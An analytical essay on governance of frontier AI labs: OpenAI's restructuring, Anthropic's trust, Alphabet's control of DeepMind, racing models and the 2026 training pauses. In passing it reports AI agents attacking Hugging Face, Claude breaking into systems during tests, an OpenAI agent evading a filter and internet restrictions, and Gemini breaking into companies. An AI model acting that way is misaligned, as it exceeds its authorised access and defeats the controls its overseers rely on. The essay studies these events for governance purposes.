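OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California an unusual chance to bargain over the company's mission. Both had a say in what happened to the nonprofit's assets because it was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. OpenAI also needed a deal. In The Conversation, the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim explains that investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business with no cap on profits.

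The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI and California set out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware endorsed. The most important for the mission are these:

- The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, appoints every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not its finances.
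- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, which could include halting a release.
- The Foundation must give that committee enough staff and resources.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board.

The rule on safety is stricter than ordinary PBC law because it excludes shareholders' interests entirely. It also partly answers Ebrahim's worry that the mission doesn't mention safety, because the memorandum does, and the attorney general who negotiated it can check whether OpenAI complies.

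The rule has a different weakness, which is that it keeps commercial motives out of safety decisions but not the goal of building AGI. Directors must consider only the mission, which is itself about AGI. A director may not argue for releasing a risky model because OpenAI needs the revenue, but could argue that delay would postpone cures for diseases or let a less careful rival take the lead, since both reasons concern the mission.

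It also applies only to decisions that the directors treat as safety and security matters. Whether to withhold a dangerous model is clearly such a decision. Committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres looks like a business decision, although it may have more effect on how fast OpenAI has to move later.

### Equity and control

The Foundation received 26% of the company's shares in the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Equity determines who gets the money, but control of the board is separate, and the Foundation kept all of it. Ebrahim confuses the two in writing that the nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

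If OpenAI issued new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, but it would still appoint every director. Microsoft has slightly more equity than the Foundation and appoints no directors.

At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $222 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. But because its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares, the Foundation loses money if it slows OpenAI down for the sake of its mission. The investors who own the rest can also refuse to fund the company if its board disappoints them.

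Ebrahim prefers arrangements in which the nonprofit gets most of the equity too. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to give 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. A similar requirement would have better protected the public's share of OpenAI's value, but it would also have tied the charity's wealth even more closely to the company's growth.

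### The first year under the agreement

On 9 September 2026, the Foundation met the deadline for a new director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. In July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, two executives from banking and finance, had joined both boards.

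*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website by critics of the restructuring, assessed the agreement's first year. Its writers say it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. They concluded that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

The criticism that Christiano's appointment was late and grudging is weak, since the memorandum required one director within a year and OpenAI appointed a well-qualified one in time. The criticism of the overlapping boards is stronger. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues. With far more than the required 2% of shares, the Foundation could also sue the company's directors for neglecting the public benefit, but the same nine people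 would have to decide whether to sue themselves.

Overlap between the boards has some advantages. Directors who sit on both know what the company is doing, which OpenAI's board struggled to find out before it dismissed Altman in 2023. They also have the same duty on both boards when making safety decisions, so the conflict is worse for fundraising and other commercial matters than for decisions about releasing a model.

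The critics also list business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a personal stake. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These interests matter legally because PBC law protects a director's balancing decision only if the director has no personal interest in it. They don't show that anyone traded safety for profit, and OpenAI may have needed the chips regardless of who owned shares in Cerebras.

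On safety, the critics say that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They doubt that a committee of part-time directors can oversee such a company. A better test of the committee would be whether it has ever stopped a release that executives wanted. California's attorney general is investigating the attack, so the office that negotiated the conditions is at least still watching the company.

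The conditions may change. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, but a successor might be more willing.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and argued that he gave it for charitable purposes. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

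After a three-week trial in Oakland in May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the time limit as three years, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed with its finding, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims.

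The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk said nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The ruling was about dates, so it supports neither conclusion. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and Coates estimated that it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. The court did not rule on either point. Musk said he would appeal.

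Time limits on lawsuits make a mission especially hard to enforce, because organisations often abandon one gradually. A donor who sued as soon as OpenAI created its for-profit arm would have had little harm to point to, but one who waited until the harm was obvious risked being too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, which is another reason the state is a more effective enforcer than a disappointed founder.

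The case did make OpenAI more accountable in one way. It forced Altman and others to testify under oath and made documents public, including many of the details about personal stakes that critics now cite.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted people other than investors to choose most of the directors, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their expertise includes AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust could elect four of seven.

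The company's registration statement divides its shares into five classes, which separate money from votes.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None on most matters | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
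| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public investors can't outvote the founders on general matters and have no say over the trust's directors. The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%, so four of them can control the whole block. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they still have reason to care about the share price. Only the trustees have both real power and no financial interest in the arrangement.

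The trust's power is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei or order the company to stop training a model. But it can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to do either. This works well for a slow disagreement about strategy, but badly if a dangerous release is a week away.

An empty board seat can weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, after one of its directors resigned in May. The board therefore had six members, three of them chosen by the trust, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. During those months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to, although it had the power to fill the seat.

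Under the arrangements Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The share offering changed whose support would be needed, and Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

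That protects the company from investors who care only about profit, but it doesn't protect anyone from the founders. If they changed their minds about safety, the trust would be the main check on them, and they could remove it with their employees' help. Anthropic argues that a body nobody could overrule would also be dangerous, because five trustees can be wrong too. The founders' special share will eventually expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

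The structure does make it harder to abandon the mission formally. By default, a Delaware company can change its purpose only if the board proposes the change and a majority of votes approves it. The founders could win that vote alone, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if somebody else acquired the trust's share.

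KSL also reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no board that can overrule its owner and no legally defined purpose of its own. It is part of Alphabet, whose directors can support its mission as long as they think doing so is good for Alphabet. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

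Alphabet's shareholders can propose resolutions at the annual meeting, such as one asking for a report on AI risks. These resolutions are generally not binding, and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about half the votes. Shareholders may lose even this limited power, because in September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, proposed to rescind the federal rule that lets them put such resolutions to a vote.

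Delaware lawyers have drafted a replacement. The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft for Revisions to the Delaware Law* (2026) would allow up to three proposals a year at companies worth $100 billion or more, giving priority to proposals whose backers own the most stock. Large pension funds could still get a question about AI safety onto the ballot, but a small campaign group probably couldn't.

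An ordinary corporation isn't necessarily worse for safety, since Alphabet's advertising revenue means DeepMind doesn't have to seek new investors. But if Alphabet's leaders lost interest in safety, nobody would have a legal right to hold them to DeepMind's mission.

### Does financial interest always win?

Lévesque examined these three structures in *Public Good or Private Gain?* by comparing what each company's legal form is supposed to achieve with what the company has done. This allows comparisons between companies and, because OpenAI has changed its form twice, over time. If legal form mattered a great deal, the companies should behave differently when money and mission conflict.

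Lévesque concluded that when their missions conflict with their financial interests, all three companies favour the financial interests. AI is so expensive that they must keep raising money regardless of their charters. Lévesque (2026) wrote in an earlier summary, in *Coming Soon*, that approaching public share offerings increase this pressure.

A lot of evidence supports this. The Future of Life Institute found that all three companies had retreated from safety pledges. Altman's return in 2023 is another example, since OpenAI's directors had legal control of the company but couldn't make anyone stay.

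Anthropic's finances show how strong the pressure could become. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, so these commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Only $70 billion is due within 12 months, however, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it received about $79 billion more from the offering. It could therefore afford to lose some revenue for safety's sake next year, but it couldn't go without growth for long, whatever its directors thought their duty was.

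Still, the claim that financial interest always wins is too strong. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the company from the nonprofit's control, though investors would have preferred a simpler structure. Anthropic and OpenAI have also delayed or paused some of their most valuable work this autumn. One can explain such decisions as protecting the companies' long-term reputations, but then almost any sacrifice would count as financial interest, and no evidence could contradict the claim.

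Three companies are also a small sample. Their similar behaviour suggests that legal form has influenced them less than competition has, but it doesn't show that legal form had no effect, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done by now without a nonprofit above it, or Anthropic without its trust. The trust gained its majority only recently and has not yet faced a public conflict with the founders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. That promise gives the trust's directors a clear standard to judge him by.

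### Other ways to enforce a mission

Lévesque argues that legal structure alone isn't enough to hold an AI company to its mission, and ends the comparison by considering other ways to enforce one. Attorneys general currently have the strongest means of enforcement, but only over OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic or Alphabet.

Consumer and securities law cover all three companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that mislead consumers, and on 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over promises as vague as "benefit humanity", so these laws work best against specific claims, such as that a company tests every model before release. Anthropic has also protected itself by warning investors that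 its public purpose may hurt the value of their shares.

More openness would help everyone who watches these companies. In October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, since outsiders can't judge a trust's independence without knowing who can change the trust. Publishing them would burden Anthropic very little.

Employees may have more influence than shareholders, because AI companies compete hard for talent. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff who object, journalists who investigate and experts who explain have achieved a lot with modest effort. But OpenAI's employees, many of whom owned equity, used their influence to bring Altman back in 2023. Staff will defend a mission only if they agree with the critics about what it requires.

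Legislation could give the public a right that corporate law doesn't, so the companies' lobbying is an important test. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. Under the draft, a government order to stop training a model would have expired after 45 days unless officials proved their case again. The draft would also have barred states from halting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even by "judicial decree". If Congress had passed it, a state attorney general could have investigated a dangerous AI company but might not have been able to stop it.

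## Can a company that aims at AGI stop when safety requires it?

A company whose mission is to make AGI benefit everyone should sometimes stop building it. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept this in principle, and in 2026 both halted some of their most important work. But companies that worry about AI also have a reason to continue, which can seem most compelling when AI looks most dangerous.

### The argument for staying in front

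Several companies can build frontier models, and at least some will continue whatever a careful company does. The leading companies have the most influence on how everyone else builds AI. If a careful company stops, a less careful one will therefore take its place, and the world will get the same technology with weaker safeguards. By this argument, a careful company should stop only if its rivals do too.

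Anthropic has argued against a pause by one laboratory alone, saying it "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider deliberation that is missing. The quotation comes second-hand from Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay.

Amodei describes one way a leading company can influence the others. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

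Critics reply that the argument assumes that other companies' speed is fixed. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than those it hoped for. If rivals speed up because of Anthropic's models, Anthropic is partly responsible for the speed it is preparing for. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can influence others without leading, which weakens the case for being first but not for staying close to the leader.

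OpenAI's founders had wanted a leading institution that put humanity first. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI and said they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that these two companies dominated progress at the frontier by September 2026. So two attempts at a careful alternative had produced the two front-runners. Neither attempt was necessarily a mistake, since somebody worse might have led without them. But any company can see itself as the careful one, and if all the leaders do, none will stop first.

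### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

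The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e·s* to it, so the cut gains it ε·*e·s*/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

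e·s/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If µ/(*e·n*) is more than 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e·n*). It rises with enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*), and falls as µ grows, because a large µ means that skill decides the race and teams gain little by taking risks.

The paper also considers teams with more information. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1, which means that the largest possible advantage in capability helps a team as much as giving up every precaution.

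| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. The paper finds one exception, which is that adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

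The more surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, and to gamble if it knows it is weak.

The model supports the critics' view that an extra company usually makes a race more dangerous. It doesn't show whether an extra *careful* company does, because all its teams have the same values and differ only in skill. It also has one finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents.

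The model's treatment of enmity may be more useful. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may be right, but in the model, teams give up safety because they believe a rival's victory would be terrible. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather have many companies succeed than see a race with a single winner. If the companies really felt this way about each other, they would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

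### Why stopping alone is hard

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, can each pause or continue. The table lists invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

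Now suppose a company that continues faces a penalty of 2, perhaps a fine or the loss of customers. Continuing then earns A 2 if B pauses and −1 if B continues, while pausing earns it 3 and 0 respectively. Pausing is therefore better for each company whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, but both companies must face it. If only A does, A pauses while B continues and gets 4.

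An agreement to pause isn't enough by itself, because each company would still gain by breaking it and would need to know whether the other was keeping it. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

The example assumes that a company would rather race than lose. If each company got −1 when neither paused, A would do better to pause even if B continued, because pausing alone would get it 0. So a company that expected the race to end in disaster would have a reason to pause alone. One that continues must think disaster fairly unlikely, or think it can make disaster less likely by taking part.

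### The pledge to pause

A company can try to bind itself to safety conditions before it faces pressure to ignore them. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Other leading companies followed with their own policies.

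Anthropic soon loosened one part of the policy. It had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, including the warning signs that a model was getting close to it, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third-level protections without having published those warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that it did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. The main list of changes on its website didn't mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

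Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic made this change itself and could restore the pledge at any time.

The new condition follows from the argument for staying in front, because a clear leader can pause without handing its place to somebody worse. But it also means the pledge would rarely apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When they are that close, no company has the lead that would require it to stop, even though that is when each has the most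 reason to cut corners.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals with dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes these as a "forcing function" to help departments work together, and says they are subject to change. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of some ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the same people to work on more urgent security improvements. The delay may well have been sensible. But unlike the old pledge, these goals don't constrain development, so Anthropic can miss one and keep training.

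### What the companies have halted

Despite the weaker pledge, Anthropic stopped more work in 2026 than in any earlier year on record, and so did OpenAI. The table lists the main cases, along with Anthropic's 2022 decision not to release the first Claude. In each case, the company made the decision itself and could reverse it.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Wish not to speed up the field | A year at most | A possible lead in chatbots |
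| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Delayed training |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training, August 2026 | Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | Delayed research |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its best models, September 2026 | An agent that evaded internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | "A real competitive cost", according to OpenAI |
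| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No new date announced | A planned October release |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | A higher safety standard, not an incident | At least six weeks | Part of its lead, and staff time |

While Anthropic was keeping Claude private, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic deserves credit for giving up a chance to do so first. But it began to deploy Claude because public models were catching up, not because of any new safety finding it had announced. This made sense if the aim was to avoid speeding up the field, since a release has less effect once others have caught up. It also meant that Anthropic would hold back only until its rivals made progress.

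OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

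The August measures didn't prevent the next incident. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. A few days later it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

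The shelved release is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a finished product for safety reasons. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve it, since a model that does things its users haven't authorised is a bad product and could expose the company to lawsuits. OpenAI continued the line of models after stopping this release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes data that OpenAI had published by late November on a newer model, GPT-6.2, and on a further internal one.

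Anthropic's November delay is different because the company says no incident caused it. It decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, so it put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

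Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up almost half of Anthropic's lead. The delay looks smaller compared with the doubled pace of progress that METR found. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's rise is weak evidence, since share prices rise for many reasons, but the announcement didn't cause a collapse. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Whether he does will be a better test of how much Anthropic is willing to lose.

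### Calls for common limits

In the autumn, people inside the companies increasingly argued that no company should have to slow down alone. Employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei linked to it in his similarly titled essay of 12 September.

Amodei had thought that earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so studying those dangers in them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 could do both. He now believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than that.

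Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training or technical progress. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. But he said companies should start agreeing on standards without waiting for new laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

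Altman agreed, and was more confident that companies could begin at once without an exemption from competition law. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", he wrote in a post quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a system is safe enough, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. This could stop a dangerous model earlier than a check before release, by which time the model exists and may have escaped its test environment. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

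Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies had continued to release advanced models.

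The most specific proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on a limit that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing the limit partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of the figures he published, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code:

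| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The right-hand column assumes natural logarithms. A token is a short piece of text. The typical probability is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the log-perplexity. Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

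Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses of the measure, including that developers use different data and that extended reasoning can make a model much more capable without improving how well it predicts text. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed nearly all of the progress between the two models, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements.

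A common limit would act like the penalty in the two-company example if every developer faced consequences for crossing it. Pachocki's proposal isn't detailed enough to do this yet. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that it leaves open which milestone would let developers continue, how to measure it and who would verify it. His one example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

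OpenAI accepted that publishing its figures would help competitors see where it stood. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, making capabilities public reduces the risk when enmity between teams is fairly low and skill matters little, but raises it when skill matters more and the teams are bitter rivals. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Since Pachocki wants an agreement, that is a good reason for OpenAI to publish.

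Eight days later, OpenAI said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. This is the clearest statement yet that OpenAI would give up part of what it is working towards. But OpenAI didn't set a numerical limit or say who would decide that a system threatened human control. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the commitment a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced that another developer had agreed to a common limit.

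### Would they stop for longer?

The pauses of 2026 are evidence that a company aiming at AGI can stop. No law forced OpenAI to shelve a model or Anthropic to delay one, and both lost time to close rivals. In the two-company example neither would have paused, so the real payoffs must be different. Fear of lawsuits, new regulation or losing staff may already act as a penalty for going ahead. The companies' leaders may also have a good reason to stop if what their models did frightened them.

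But most of the pauses followed incidents, and pausing after an incident only works if the first serious one does limited damage. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A company that waited for such an event would stop too late. Outsiders also can't press a company to stop over an incident they don't know about. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

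Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company can stop in advance. The delay was short, though, and Anthropic set the standard, judged its own progress and will decide when to resume. Embedded evaluators can report that a company is proceeding too soon, but they can't stop it.

It is harder to know whether either company would stop development for years. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely. Mowshowitz points out that he doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can, or why he is confident that the company would notice if it couldn't. The people who would have to notice have spent years building the AI.

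Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he wouldn't. If that is right, even an agreement that ended the race would not be enough to make Anthropic stop, because Amodei would still think AI worth building.

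## What could an AI laboratory aim at instead?

The main alternatives to AGI as a laboratory's goal range from giving up any single goal to building superintelligence under stricter conditions. Three tests for these alternatives follow from the critique of AGI goals: whether they reduce the pressure to build more capable systems or only rename it, whether they let governance shape decisions before building starts, and whether they can compete with general models for money and users.

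| Goal | What the laboratory would build | Weakens the pull? | Governance before building? | Can it compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many specific goals | Tools for particular needs | Yes | Yes | Only with other funding |
| One domain | Specialised systems such as AlphaFold | Largely | Rarely | In some domains |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many systems, each with a limited task | No, but it limits autonomy | Possible, service by service | Unclear |
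| Scientist AI | A system that predicts but doesn't act | Partly | Not by itself | Perhaps as a check on other AI |
| Humanist superintelligence | Very capable AI within set limits | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Safe superintelligence | Superintelligence, with no earlier products | No | No | For investors, so far |

### Many specific goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who described the six traps, would replace AGI with many precisely stated goals. They argue that when a goal is vague, the people who build the system can interpret it to suit themselves, while outsiders may assume the system does something else. They would also spread computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. End users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data would help choose the goals.

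Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, told Hendrix that she once worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people and AGI was irrelevant. A laboratory with such a goal might build a device for people who have lost their voice, and measure how quickly and accurately they can talk with it. Once a small model worked well enough, the laboratory would have little reason to train a larger one.

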